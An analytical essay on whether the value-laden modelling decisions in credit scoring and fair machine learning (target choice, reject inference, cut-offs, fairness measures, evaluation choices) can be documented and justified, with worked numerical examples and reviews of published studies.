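# Can the ethical choices in fair machine learning be explained, traced and justified? The case of credit scoring

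## How a credit model is built and where fairness enters

Credit scoring uses a statistical model to estimate how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. The model turns facts about the applicant, such as income and missed payments, into a number, and the lender approves or refuses the loan based on that number. Large retail stores and finance companies in the United States began using credit scoring in the late 1950s, according to the Federal Reserve's *Report to the Congress on Credit Scoring* (2007), and by the end of the 1970s most of the country's largest banks and card issuers used it too.

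With credit scoring, loan officers no longer decide each case individually, but people still make many decisions about the model. They decide what counts as failing to repay, whose past loans the model learns from, which facts it may use and what score is good enough. Each of these is a modelling decision, meaning any choice that people make in building, testing or using a model, and each can change who gets a loan. Fair machine learning, the field that measures and tries to reduce unequal results between groups, adds further choices. To judge whether lenders can explain all these choices, trace effects back to them and justify them, it helps to follow how a model is built.

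### From past loans to a working model

"Will not repay" is too vague to predict, so a model's builders first choose a specific event and a period in which it must occur. Bücker, Szepannek and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency, Auditability and eXplainability of Machine Learning Models in Credit Scoring*, built a model from the records of 10,459 people who had applied for a home-equity credit line. FICO, the company behind the most widely used US credit score, supplied the data. Customers counted as bad if they were more than 90 days overdue at any point within 24 months. A borrower who was once 95 days late therefore counted as bad even after paying in full, while one who was 80 days late three times counted as good. The FDIC's *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of a US bank supervisor's examination manual whose text dates from 2007, notes that the definition differs among banks,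 especially between those that lend to borrowers with strong credit and those that lend to borrowers with weak credit. It also need not match the definition the same bank uses to write off loans.

The lender next needs data on past applicants, but it knows how a loan turned out only if it made the loan. Researchers call this difficulty selective labels, and it can leave most outcomes missing. *Hidden Tails* (2026) counts 53,367 loans issued and 337,277 applications rejected by the US online lender LendingClub in 2012, so repayment records exist for roughly one application in seven. *The price of a weak shadow variable* (2026) describes a German bank that accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applications and saw 169 defaults among them. The bank has no repayment outcomes for the other 5,780.

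The builders can leave out rejected applicants, but then the model learns only from the kind of people the lender already approved. Or they can guess how the rejected applicants would have done, a practice called reject inference. The FDIC manual describes this as normal practice. A typical sample has at least 1,000 good accounts, 1,000 bad ones and about 750 rejected applicants, whom the builders sort into good and bad by assumption. Lending to people the lender would otherwise refuse, just to see whether they repay, costs too much. However, *The price of a weak shadow variable* cites a 2026 finding by Scarone and Baeza-Yates that, over a cycle of retraining, reject inference methods can raise a model's accuracy while its recall (the share of the cases it should catch that it does catch) collapses.

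Even the records of people who did get loans can be lopsided. Mitchell, Potash and colleagues (2018), in *Prediction-Based Decisions and Fairness*, point out that some repayment histories cover only loans from formal institutions. Immigrant communities have, at least historically, borrowed more through informal channels, and these histories omit debts repaid to a cousin or a savings club.

Then the builders choose variables. A credit record can yield hundreds, but a typical finished model uses eight to fifteen, according to the Federal Reserve. Some variables are off limits because they are protected attributes, traits such as race, sex or age on which the law forbids discrimination, though US rules let lenders use age in restricted ways. Lenders could once use sex, and *Best Practices for Responsible Machine Learning in Credit Scoring* (Valdrighi, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) describes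 an early credit formula from 1941 that gave women extra points. Builders also drop some variables by choice. In *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, Poretschkin and Naeven (2026) built two scoring models from public data on 150,000 borrowers and removed age and number of dependants "for ethical reasons" before fitting either model.

Removing a protected attribute from a model may not remove its influence, because other variables can stand in for it as proxies, as a postcode may for race. Hurlin, Pérignon and Saurin (2024), in *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models*, tested this on a set of retail borrowers. The models failed their fairness tests when gender was an input. Most passed once it was removed, but some highly flexible machine-learning models still failed. Lenders try to catch proxies by inspecting the variables. Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026), in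 *The Fair Lending Model*, interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors in US lending. One regulator described firms keeping a red list of banned variables, a yellow list of those that need a closer look, and a green list of those plainly connected to credit.

Training is the step that looks most like pure mathematics. In the classic form of the model, the scorecard, the builders cut each variable into ranges, or bins, and give each bin a weight:

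weight = ln (share of all repayers who fall in the bin ÷ share of all defaulters who fall in it)

In the data that Poretschkin and Naeven used, the top bin for monthly income held 13.7% of the repayers and 8.7% of the defaulters, which gives ln(13.7/8.7), or 0.45. A standard technique called logistic regression then looks for the coefficients b that best fit the past outcomes in

P(repay) = 1 / (1 + e^−z), where z = b₀ + b₁w₁ + b₂w₂ + …

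and each w is the weight of the bin into which the applicant falls. Finally the builders rescale the result into points, so that, say, 20 more points double the odds of repayment. A sample card in the same paper adds 5 points for a monthly income of 10,000 or more and takes off 29 for two or more payments that were 30 to 59 days late.

Builders still adjust some bins by hand. When Bücker and colleagues used an algorithm to bin the variable "months since the most recent delinquency", the default rate did not consistently rise or fall across the bins. Their brief required it to, so they merged the second and third bins by hand. As a result, applicants with different records and different observed default rates got the same points. Builders who use machine learning instead of a scorecard have fewer bins to merge but more settings to choose, and Hurlin and colleagues found that the training settings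 strongly affect how fair the model is.

A credit score only ranks people. To turn the ranking into decisions, the lender sets a cut-off and refuses applicants who score below it. Figures from FICO's maker, which the Federal Reserve reproduces, show that about 40% of new accounts went bad among people who scored below 520, compared with fewer than 1% among those who scored 760 or above. Where to set the cut-off between those scores is a matter of business strategy, which the data alone can't settle. According to the FDIC manual, managers weigh the revenue from extra approvals against the cost of the extra bad loans, and a bank that wants to grow can lower its cut-off and accept higher losses.

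Before release, the builders test how well the model's scores separate repayers from defaulters, using cases they kept out of training; Bücker and colleagues held back a quarter of theirs. US lenders also test riskier models for gaps between groups, and they must choose how to measure them. Some of the people Black and colleagues interviewed compare groups' approval rates. A lawyer explained that one institution instead compares the model's predictions with each group's past default rate, and rates the model low-risk if it makes the existing gap no worse. A model could easily pass that test and still approve groups at very different rates.

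Once in use, a model becomes less accurate as the economy and the applicants change. The lender can narrow its market, commission a new model or move the cut-off. The FDIC manual describes moving the cut-off as one of the most common remedies and often the easiest. Generic scores are typically re-estimated every couple of years. Someone again has to decide how much decline to accept in the meantime, and one vendor told Black and colleagues that lenders let performance fall by 2.5 or 5 percent before they retrain. When they do retrain, the newest repayment records come from people the old model approved, so the new model also lacks data on how the refused applicants would have repaid.

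### Three measures of fairness

Groups often differ in their base rate, the share of members who have the outcome being predicted (here, those who would repay). Most of the difficulty in measuring fairness comes from that difference. For two groups, A and B, P(approve | A) is the share of group A that the model approves. P(approve | A, repay) is the share approved among members of A who would repay, and P(approve | A, default) is the share approved among those who would default.

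- Demographic parity holds when approval rates are equal: P(approve | A) = P(approve | B).
- Equalized odds holds when approval rates are equal among those who would repay, and also among those who would default: P(approve | repay, A) = P(approve | repay, B), and P(approve | default, A) = P(approve | default, B).
- Predictive parity holds when equal shares of the approved repay: P(repay | approve, A) = P(repay | approve, B).

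In *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021) call the same ideas independence, separation and sufficiency. They recommend equalized odds for lending because either kind of error can harm an applicant. A wrongly refused applicant misses an opportunity, and a wrongly approved one ends up in debt with a damaged credit record.

Suppose groups A and B each have 1,000 applicants, of whom 800 in A and 600 in B would repay. In both groups, the model approves 90% of those who would repay and 30% of those who would default.

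| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Would repay (base rate) | 800 (80%) | 600 (60%) |
| Approved, would repay | 720 | 540 |
| Approved, would default | 60 | 120 |
| All approved (approval rate) | 780 (78%) | 660 (66%) |
| Share of the approved who repay | 92.3% | 81.8% |
| Refused, would have repaid | 80 | 60 |

Equalized odds holds exactly. Demographic parity fails by 12 percentage points and predictive parity by about 10.5. Under the US employment guidelines that Hurlin and colleagues cite, an approval ratio below 0.8 is evidence of adverse impact. B's approval rate is 0.85 of A's, which is above that threshold.

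Both failures follow from the difference in base rates. The gap between the groups' approval rates equals the difference between the approval rates for repayers and defaulters times the difference between the base rates: (0.9 − 0.3) × (0.8 − 0.6) = 0.12. Predictive parity fails because the model approves repayers at three times the rate of defaulters in both groups, which makes the odds of repayment among approved applicants three times those in their group as a whole. The odds rise from 4 to 1 to 12 to 1 in A, and from 1.5 to 1 to 4.5 to 1 in B, which correspond to the 92.3% and 81.8% in the table. No model that approves anyone can satisfy all three measures while the base rates differ, though Kozodoi and colleagues found on seven real data sets that a lender can sometimes come close to satisfying several at once.

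A real lender would not have the table's last row, because it cannot see which of the people it refused would have repaid. It can count approvals and see whether approved borrowers repay or default, but to check equalized odds it has to estimate what the refused applicants would have done, which involves the guesswork of reject inference.

A lender dissatisfied with its results on these measures can make a fairness intervention, a change meant to bring the model closer to satisfying a chosen measure. It can alter the training data before the model learns from them, for instance by giving some cases more weight. It can add a penalty or constraint to the training procedure, which narrows the gap between groups but loses some accuracy. It can also keep the model as it is and change its scores or decisions afterwards, for instance by setting a different cut-off for each group. Any of these interventions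 can improve one measure and worsen another. In the example, equal approval rates would violate equalized odds unless the model stopped distinguishing repayers from defaulters at all.

### The argument under examination

Researchers noticed early that somebody's values enter along the way. Mitchell and colleagues wrote that builders often make their choices and assumptions implicitly, and that any definition of fairness encodes social goals in mathematical form. *On the (im)possibility of fairness* (2016) showed that some notions of fairness are incompatible, and concluded that the value assumptions behind them "should always be made explicit". Ten years on, *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) turns the point into a requirement to document the reasons for choosing a fairness measure as well as the measure itself. Set out in full, the argument runs:

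1. Modelling decisions are value-laden: they could reasonably have gone otherwise, and the options differ in their effects on things people care about.
2. Fairness interventions add such decisions and do not remove them.
3. The people whom these decisions affect, and the authorities that supervise lenders, are owed an account of them.
4. Explaining a model's outputs, for instance by listing what pulled an applicant's score down, does not give that account.
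5. So lenders should record the decisions and justify them, which means giving reasons that show a choice to be acceptable and not only a history of how it came about.
6. Working lenders can do this.

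## When a modelling decision is an ethical choice

A modelling decision is value-laden, in the sense of the first premise, if it meets two conditions. First, a competent builder with the same data, tools and budget could reasonably have chosen differently. Second, the options differ in how they affect things people care about, such as getting a loan, staying out of debt or being treated the same as other applicants.

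Some modelling decisions clearly don't qualify as ethical choices. A scorecard's bin weights use natural logarithms, but base-10 logarithms would give every applicant the same points after rescaling. Leaving race out of a US scoring model affects many people, but the law gives the lender no reasonable alternative. The cut-off clearly qualifies, because two sensible managers could set it differently and moving it changes who gets a loan. How useful the premise is depends on whether most modelling decisions are more like the cut-off or the choice of logarithm.

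### Four meanings of "value-laden"

People who disagree about whether a choice is value-laden often mean different things by the term. In *What does it mean to say that science is value-laden?*, Ward distinguishes four meanings. Values can motivate a choice, justify it or influence it indirectly, or the choice can affect something people value.

Suppose a bank manager raises the cut-off because she gets a bonus for low losses. Her motive is money, but a different reason may justify the change, for instance that fewer customers will end up with debts they can't repay, whether or not she thought of this. The analyst who carries it out follows a company template, which the directors wrote after a discrimination complaint. Their concern for equal treatment shapes his work even if he has never heard of the complaint. (Ward's example of this third meaning is a 2015 policy of the US National Institutes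 of Health, which encouraged researchers to break down their data by sex. It influenced many scientists who had no views on the matter.) Finally, the higher cut-off affects the people the bank now refuses.

The first premise uses the fourth meaning, so the builders' intentions don't matter. Bücker and colleagues merged two bins because their brief called for default rates that moved in one direction. The merge changed some applicants' points, whether or not anyone was thinking about fairness.

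This makes the premise easy to satisfy, perhaps too easy. Sterkenburg reports in *Values in Machine Learning* that Ward considers it "basically tautological" that choices with a risk of harmful error affect things people value. For the cut-off, that is surely right. But somebody has to test whether the way a builder encodes a category or divides up a data set changes anyone's chances of a loan, because the definition alone doesn't settle it. If a decision is value-laden in this fourth sense, there is something to justify, but its maker need not have done anything wrong or even have had an opinion.

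### The cut-off and the cost of being wrong

The best-known argument that technical work involves values concerns inductive risk, the risk of being wrong in drawing a conclusion from incomplete evidence. *In defence of the value free ideal* (Betz, 2013) traces the argument to a 1953 paper by the philosopher Richard Rudner. Evidence never settles a scientific hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one must decide how much evidence is enough, which depends on how bad it would be to be wrong. Sterkenburg repeats an example from the philosopher Gabbrielle Johnson, in which a program that recognises human shapes can be allowed more mistakes if it switches on an office light than if it steers a car.

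A lender faces the same problem with every applicant, and here one can write it down. Let p be the probability that the applicant repays, G the lender's gain if they do and L its loss if they don't. If the lender refuses, it gains and loses nothing. Approving the loan pays on average when p × G is greater than (1 − p) × L, which puts the cut-off at

p* = L / (G + L)

With a gain of $500 and a loss of $4,500, the lender should approve anyone whose chance of repaying is above 90%.

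This counts only the lender's money, and either kind of error can harm the applicant too. Call the benefit of the loan to a borrower who repays B (it might buy the car that gets them to a better job) and the harm to one who defaults D. The cut-off becomes

p* = (L + D) / (G + B + L + D)

If B is worth $1,000 and the lender ignores D, the cut-off falls to 75%. If the lender also values D at $9,000, the cut-off returns to 90%. An applicant with an 80% chance of repaying gets the loan only when the cut-off is 75%, though nothing about the applicant or the model has changed. A lender can use repayment records to help estimate G and L, but not to determine how much weight it should give to B and D.

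The first and last of these lenders also reach the same cut-off for different reasons. One is protecting its own money, and the other is partly protecting borrowers from debt. Their decisions look identical from the outside, so it helps to keep Ward's meanings apart.

Errors arise in the data as well as in a model's output. Sullivan's *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* describes a study of racial bias in US police stops that used records of each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers suggested that drivers' own descriptions, or a third person's judgement from the licence photo, might contain fewer errors. Sullivan argues that deciding which of these records is wrong requires a view about what race is. A lender that tests its model for racial gaps also has to assign applicants to racial groups, and it can't measure the error in those assignments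 until it has decided what counts as a correct one.

### Choosing what to predict

Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, use "problem formulation" to mean turning a vague goal into a question that a model can answer. One of them spent six months in 2017 as a data scientist at a US company they call DataVector. A subsidiary, "CarCorp", sold car dealers the details of people with poor credit who wanted a car loan. CarCorp hoped to improve the "quality" of these leads so that the dealers would keep buying them.

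The staff first defined a good lead as a person whom a particular dealer would finance. That meant matching people to dealers, but few dealers told CarCorp whom they had approved. So the staff turned to credit scores, which they had for about a tenth of the leads, and only as ranges. The ranges from different suppliers overlapped. Market analysis and word of mouth suggested that a score above 500 greatly improved a person's chances of getting financing, so the task became predicting whether a person's score was above or below 500. Many people were in the range from 476 to 525, where the models did little better than chance. The company eventually halted the project.

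The two versions of the task would have treated people differently. Matching each person to the dealer most likely to say yes would have given nearly everyone some chance, but it would also have preserved any prejudices the dealers already had. Sorting at 500 would have cut off everyone below the line, including people whom some dealers might have financed, but it could also have led dealers to consider customers unlike those they had financed before. Passi and Barocas don't think either is obviously better, and they report that the staff never explicitly debated the ethics of the choice. The availability and price of data had much more influence. This is a single case, chosen because the process of formulating the problem was so visible, and the model never went into use. It is good evidence of how such choices come about, but not of how often they hurt anyone.

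A lender that decides what counts as a bad loan is also formulating a problem. Suppose three people each borrow $10,000 over five years at 15% interest, with monthly payments of about $238. The lender spends $400 processing each loan and pays 4% interest on the money it lends.

Ana does seasonal work. She falls 95 days behind in the first winter, catches up in spring and repays everything. Ben pays on time for four years, then loses his job and never pays again. By then he has paid about $11,400, enough to cover the loan, the lender's own interest costs and processing. Cara inherits some money and pays off her loan after two months. The lender earns about $250 in interest from her, less than it spent on processing.

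| What the model predicts | Ana | Ben | Cara |
|---|---|---|---|
| More than 90 days overdue within 24 months | Bad | Good | Good |
| Not repaid in full over the loan's life | Good | Bad | Good |
| Loses the lender money | Good | Good | Bad |

Each target classes a different person as the bad customer, so a model trained on many such cases would learn to avoid different kinds of people depending on the target. A lender could defend any of the three. The 90-day target lets it use fairly recent loans, whereas the lifetime target means waiting five years for the outcomes, so the model learns from people who applied five years ago. Profit is closest to what the lender's owners want, but it ranks someone who pays interest for years above someone who clears the debt at once.

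Passi and Barocas list three ways the choice of target can produce unequal results between groups. The groups may differ in the target itself, as they would here if one group did more seasonal work. The records may measure the target less accurately for one group. Or the available data may predict it less well for one group. Inaccurate records are the hardest of these to catch, because the builders normally test the model on records with the same flaw.

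### Can modellers report probabilities and leave the values to the lender?

Many scientists and some philosophers would accept all this about cut-offs and still deny that modelling involves values. Betz gives a moral defence of the value-free ideal, which holds that moral and political values should play no part in justifying scientific findings. He argues that legitimate institutions should set collective goals in a democracy. Experts who mix their own values into their findings take some of that power for themselves, and they also reduce the autonomy of individuals who rely on the findings.

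Under this ideal, the modeller reports that an applicant has an 86% chance of repaying, and the lender decides whether that is high enough. On the usual reading of a 1956 paper, the philosopher Richard Jeffrey answered Rudner in much the same way, arguing that scientists needn't accept or reject hypotheses because they can report how probable the hypotheses are. Credit scoring seems to suit this division of labour, since lenders with different appetites for risk can use the same generic score and set their own cut-offs. Responsibility for a bad cut-off then clearly lies with the lender that set it.

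Betz's version doesn't even need exact probabilities. In his reconstruction, his opponents argue that scientists must accept or reject unhedged claims to be useful, that doing so under uncertainty means choosing how much risk of error to tolerate, and that neither logic nor evidence settles that choice. Betz rejects the first step because experts can instead give a range, run several models and report all the results, or say what follows from a given assumption. If they weaken a claim enough, it is beyond reasonable doubt and they no longer have to decide what risk of error to run.

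Sikorski (2024) argues in *Values, Bias and Replicability* that if values may help to justify a scientific result, we have to accept some of the bad practices behind science's replication crisis as legitimate. By the same reasoning, a software vendor could pick the fairness test that makes its product look best and defend the choice as a value judgement.

This is a strong position, and it is partly right about the cut-off. The philosopher Heather Douglas, whom Betz quotes, makes the usual objection that even an expert who reports only uncertainties has to judge whether the estimate of uncertainty is good enough, and that this judgement depends on what happens if it isn't. Betz regards doubts about the estimate as a kind of unreasonable scepticism, but they seem to me ordinary in the case of a credit model.

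A lender never sees whether the people it refused would have repaid, so any probability it gives for applicants like them rests on assumptions it can't check. Sterkenburg points out that even Jeffrey saw "great difficulties" in the view that scientists should report only probabilities. *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal* disputes Betz's main example, the United Nations climate panel, arguing that the panel still has to "translate" its claims.

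A more basic problem is that somebody has to choose the target, the data and the error measure before there is any probability to report. "An 86% chance of repaying" might mean an 86% chance of not being more than 90 days overdue within 24 months, according to a model trained on people the lender approved in the past to minimise one particular measure of error. Sterkenburg, who is otherwise sympathetic to the technical side, treats the form of a model's outputs and the loss function (the formula that scores how wrong a prediction is) as part of stating the problem. A modeller who declines to make value judgements about Ana, Ben and Cara still has to give the computer data in which one of them is labelled "bad".

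Betz answers that the modeller can make the choices part of the claim, for example by saying that the chance is 86% given the 90-day target, these data and this error measure. That is honest and useful. But it amounts to writing down the decisions and showing them to the people who rely on the model, which is most of what the argument under examination would require. The lender also still has to act on one set of choices, because it can't both approve and refuse Ana.

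The opposite mistake is to treat every technical reason as a moral preference in disguise. Sterkenburg discusses a 1989 program that learned to read handwritten digits. Its designers built in the knowledge that a feature worth detecting in one part of an image is probably worth detecting elsewhere. Whatever their moral views, they had good reason to expect this to make the program more accurate. They also made choices for convenience, such as using an error measure that suited their training method. Credit modellers also make decisions for accuracy and convenience. A good technical reason may be enough to justify a decision, but the decision can still affect who gets a loan.

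### One prediction task, 61,440 models

Betz advises running the alternatives and reporting the whole range. Simson, Pfisterer and Kern (2024) did something close to this for fairness in *One Model Many Scores*, an early demonstration of how much ordinary modelling decisions can matter. They borrowed a method from psychology called multiverse analysis, in which researchers list the decisions behind a result, run every combination of options and look at the full spread of results.

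They didn't use credit data. Their models predicted which Americans under 65 with incomes below $30,000 had public health insurance, based on a large census survey. They considered nine design decisions:

- whether to leave out race, sex, both or neither (4 options)
- which racial groups, if any, to drop from the training data (5)
- whether to rescale numerical variables (2)
- how to bin age (4) and income (4)
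- how to turn categories into numbers (2)
- which type of model to use (4)
- how to divide the data into a training set and a test set (4)
- where to set the cut-off (3)

Multiplying these gives 61,440 combinations, and they trained and tested a model for each. They measured unfairness by the equalized-odds gap. To calculate it, they compared two rates across racial groups, the share of insured people and the share of uninsured people whom the model classed as insured. The gap is the larger of the two differences, and it ranges from 0, when equalized odds holds exactly, to 1.

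The gap ranged from 0 to 1 and was only weakly related to how well the models performed. Its correlation with the F1 score, a common measure that balances missed cases against false alarms, was 0.149, so in a straight-line fit performance accounts for about 2% of the variation in the gap. How the data was divided explained 37.5% of that variation, the cut-off explained 8.1%, and the combination of the two explained a further 31.3%. No other decision or combination explained as much as 1%.

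Modelling decisions are hard to justify one at a time because the effect of one on fairness can depend on another. When the researchers split the data so that the training and test sets had equal shares of insured people, the cut-off based on the most extreme 10% of scores gave the least fair models. With every other split, it gave the fairest models on average. A judgement about whether the 10% cut-off was fair would therefore depend on how the data was split, which most people would regard as a routine step.

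### How much of the spread is real?

It's odd that the division of the data matters so much, because how a large data set is divided ought to make little difference to the model. The likely cause is how the researchers measured the gap.

They compared nine racial groups, which makes 36 pairs, and took the largest difference between any pair. The smallest group made up 0.01% of the training data, and the two smallest together 0.33%. In a test set of 50,000 people, 0.01% is five people. If two of those five have public insurance, one person changes the share the model correctly identifies by 50 percentage points. Taking the worst of 36 comparisons tends to select chance differences like this. Much of the 37.5% could therefore be due to which few people from the smallest groups ended up in the test set when the data was divided.

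Simson and colleagues repeated the whole analysis five times with different random divisions of the data. The overall spread and how much each decision mattered were very similar each time. This doesn't rule out tiny groups as the cause of the effect, because the division would then matter in every repeat, even if a different option came out worst each time. A rerun that included only groups with several hundred people in the test set would help to settle whether tiny groups are the cause.

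There are other reasons not to read the range from 0 to 1 as the range open to a conscientious builder. Some of the options are unreasonable, such as dropping racial groups, which the researchers strongly discourage. Some of the models were useless, with F1 scores as low as 0. A gap of 0 isn't always an achievement, since a model can reach it by giving everybody the same answer. Lenders also have fewer options, because credit scoring is heavily regulated, which Simson and colleagues say gives builders clearer guidelines. They claim only that such decisions can matter, and make no general claim about which matter most.

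That more modest claim still holds, and it is enough to show that one can't dismiss a decision as merely technical before testing it. The test needn't use the full set of models. Random samples of just 1% of the models, about 600, gave estimates of how much each decision mattered that correlated at 0.996 with those from the full set, though the samples were much worse at ranking the minor decisions. A lender could run a similar test with its own data and a better measure. Until lenders do, the size of the effect in credit remains unknown.

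### Fairness hacking

In a second study, Simson and colleagues kept the models the same and changed only how they evaluated them. They could compare all nine racial groups with each other or the white majority with everyone else, keep small groups in the test data or drop them, and test on everyone or on one of six subsets, such as Los Angeles only or US citizens only. That makes 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways to evaluate the same model with the same measure of fairness.

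For 94.51% of the models, the best and worst results differed by at least 0.9. For 5.80%, the results spanned the full range from 0 to 1. One model, chosen because its results varied by a typical amount, scored 0.638 in the original evaluation and a perfect 0 in another.

Simson and colleagues call it fairness hacking when someone exploits this freedom to make a discriminating model look fair. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until a result counts as statistically significant. Other researchers have used "fairness hacking" for the related trick of trying several measures of fairness and reporting only the most flattering. Simson and colleagues show that someone can make a discriminating model look fair without changing the measure.

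Tiny groups and the worst-pair comparison probably inflate these figures as well. That is part of the problem here, because it gives a lender a statistical reason to merge all minorities into one group. Merging makes the statistics more reliable, but it can also hide a model that fails one minority badly. A lender might merge them for either reason, and its report would look the same. Sikorski's worry about values applies here with some force, but banning values from the evaluation wouldn't help, because somebody has to decide which groups to compare. Simson and colleagues recommend publishing the results of all the evaluations, which makes it much harder to pick the flattering one, at least if whoever lists them is honest.

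### Equally accurate models that disagree

If one model predicts repayment better than another, that is a good reason to choose it. But models are often equally accurate, and accuracy then cannot settle the choice, even though the models may make different predictions about the same applicant.

Suppose two models each get 100 out of 1,000 applicants wrong. They agree about everyone if they are wrong about the same 100, but disagree about 200 if they have no errors in common. In that case, whether one in five applicants gets a loan depends on which model the lender picks, and the lender cannot choose between them on accuracy. In general, two models with error rate e can disagree about up to a fraction 2e of applicants.

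Researchers call this model multiplicity. Simson and colleagues cite work in which different random samples from one data set led to different predictions for the same person, and other work in which the choice of target strongly affected fairness. In their own results, most of the models had similar F1 scores but very different equalized-odds gaps. Again, the data isn't about loans, and the warning about tiny groups applies. The closest evidence from lending so far is Hurlin and colleagues' finding that training settings strongly affect how fair a credit model is.

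Equally accurate models may be harder to identify in lending than elsewhere, because a lender can check accuracy only on people who got loans. Two models may do equally well on these borrowers but disagree widely about the people the lender has always refused, and nobody would know which model was right.

Ties in accuracy between models matter for the first premise because they remove the best reason for saying that a decision couldn't reasonably have gone otherwise. They also help a lender that wants to treat groups more equally, since it may be able to do so without losing accuracy. This may not reassure an applicant who is refused under one model but would have been approved under the other.

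### Seeds, defaults and decisions nobody noticed

A random seed is a number that starts a computer's random-number generator. It can determine, for example, which past borrowers go into the training data. A builder who sets the seed to 42 could have chosen 43 instead, and that might have changed the outcome for some applicants near the cut-off. The choice therefore seems to meet both conditions, but it would be silly to ask the builder to justify choosing 42 over 43.

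Ward discusses a similar puzzle. Some philosophers argue that a scientist can always avoid a value-laden choice by tossing a coin. Ward replies that the choice has the same effects whether or not a coin decided it. A scientist who tosses a coin doesn't have to justify the result by appeal to values, but only because they have given up on justifying it at all.

A lender can reasonably be asked to explain why it relied on one seed. It could have trained the model with fifty seeds and averaged the scores, or sent applicants whose result changes with the seed to a human, and these options differ in cost and in their effects on people. Trying fifty seeds and keeping the one with the best fairness result is fairness hacking, because the seed is then no longer effectively random.

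Default settings are easier to judge. Much software approves anyone with a predicted probability of at least 0.5 unless the user changes it. By the first cut-off formula above, this is right only if an unpaid loan costs the lender exactly as much as a good loan earns, which is rarely true. The software's developers chose this setting for users in general, but a builder who keeps it also makes a choice, and adopts the assumption without examining it. Even careful researchers accept defaults. Simson and colleagues used their software package's default worst-pair comparison, which probably accounts for much of the spread in their results.

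The hardest case is a decision that people make without noticing. At CarCorp, the line at 500 began as a convenient way to deal with overlapping ranges and ended up defining who was worth a dealer's time. Passi and Barocas quote an earlier report on how people make many such decisions quickly, before they know whether the project will work, and rarely revisit them. On the definition used here, the line was value-laden, even if one could say it wasn't a decision because nobody weighed any options. The company could have done otherwise, and the people below 500 would have lost just as much as if the choice had been deliberate.

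The company can't report ethical reasons for drawing the line, because it had none. Once somebody has noticed the line, though, the company has a decision to justify, because it can look for alternatives, test what they would change and decide whether to keep the line.

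## What a fairness intervention assumes

A lender that finds a gap between groups in its approvals can use ready-made software to narrow it. The lender supplies the data, each applicant's group and the name of a fairness measure, and the software adjusts the model. The second premise of the argument under examination is that fairness interventions add value-laden decisions rather than remove them, even though using software can seem like a way to avoid such decisions.

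A fairness intervention adds at least one new decision, the choice of a fairness measure. Binns (2017) points out in *Fairness in Machine Learning* that some of these measures are incompatible, so someone has to choose between them before the technical work can start. That choice also commits the lender to beliefs about why the groups differ, and the lender can't use its repayment records to check whether those beliefs are true.

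### Where a gap between groups comes from

Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2021), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, follow a difference between groups through four stages, which they call spaces:

- potential, or what a person could have become, given what they were born with
- actual traits, such as a person's real ability to repay a loan now
- measured traits, meaning what the records show, such as income and late payments
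- decisions, meaning the model's predictions and the approvals that follow from them

Groups that start out equal can become unequal at any step. Unequal circumstances can turn equal potential into unequal abilities, which Hertweck and colleagues call life's bias. Records can misstate those abilities, which is measurement bias. In *Are There Exceptions to Goodhart's Law?*, Weerts, Royakkers and Pechenizkiy (2022) use the same four spaces and add technical bias, a gap that the model introduces, for instance because the available data predict less well for one group.

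Both papers use an example from Binns's later work. A bank's records show that women have repaid less often than men. The bank's clerks may have given men more time to pay, so that equally reliable men and women ended up with different records. Or women may really have found it harder to repay, because they were more often single parents with unpredictable expenses. The first explanation is measurement bias and the second is life's bias, but the bank's records would look the same in either case.

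If the clerks' leniency explains the whole gap, women and men are equally able to repay, and equal approval rates correct a mistake. This is the simplest case for demographic parity. Equalized odds would be a poor guide because the bank would have to calculate it from the same distorted records.

If single parenthood explains the gap, the bank also needs a view on whether the gap is just. Luck egalitarians hold that inequalities are just only if they result from people's choices rather than luck, so they would probably object to a woman losing a loan because of how society divides childcare. Other views accept more inequalities as just. Hertweck and colleagues mention the position that parents do no injustice by reading bedtime stories to their children, even if this raises their test scores and is more common in some cultures than others. Someone who thinks a gap arose justly has no reason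 of justice to want equal approval rates.

This suggests a rule that demographic parity should be imposed if, and only if, the groups had equal potential and either faulty records or injustice produced the gap. Hertweck and colleagues reject both the "if" and the "only if". They imagine a painful disease that is more common in one group because discrimination has forced its members to live near polluting factories. A treatment given before birth cures the disease but causes monthly migraines. With a perfect test, more of that group would be treated. Demographic parity would be wrong here, even though injustice produced the gap, because equal treatment rates would leave a sick child untreated or give a healthy one migraines.

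In their other example, rescue drones go where they are likely to save the most lives after a flood. They therefore go mainly to the crowded city, and a group that lives mostly in the suburbs has a tenth of the other group's chance of rescue. More equal chances seem fairer, even if no injustice led anyone to live in the suburbs. (They admit that this example is less conclusive than the first, since sending drones to the suburbs costs lives.)

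The disease example shows that a decision's effect on the person who receives it also matters. Weerts and colleagues therefore add a fifth space, for the benefit or harm of each decision. A job interview benefits any qualified candidate, whereas a loan benefits a borrower who can repay it and can harm one who can't. Equal loan approval rates don't bring equal benefits, so it makes more sense to compare repayers and defaulters separately across groups, as equalized odds does.

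| Why the groups' results differ | Measure this may support | What else has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| The records understate one group's ability to repay | Demographic parity | The groups are in fact equally able to repay |
| Injustice has made one group less able to repay | Demographic parity | The groups had equal potential, and a loan benefits anyone who gets it |
| Injustice has made one group less able to repay | Equalized odds | Default harms the borrower, and a wrongful refusal is worse for someone in the disadvantaged group |
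| The model predicts less well for one group | Equalized odds | The records are accurate |

Researchers have rarely tested such beliefs about causes on loans. *Decomposing Discrimination* (2026) cites a review of 414 articles, published from 2013 to 2024, which found none that applied counterfactual fairness to real credit data. A decision is counterfactually fair if the person would have received the same decision had they belonged to another group, and checking this requires a full map of what causes what. *Decomposing Discrimination* applies a different causal method to a large set of credit decisions, so some testing is possible. But a lender that picks a measure from a software menu is usually guessing which row of the table applies.

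### Why the measures conflict

As the earlier two-group example showed, a model that satisfies equalized odds normally fails the other two measures when base rates differ. One exception is a model that approves no defaulters, which also satisfies predictive parity because everyone it approves repays, but it still fails demographic parity. A perfect model would approve the 800 people in A and the 600 in B who would repay, so a lender that insisted on demographic parity would have to reject it.

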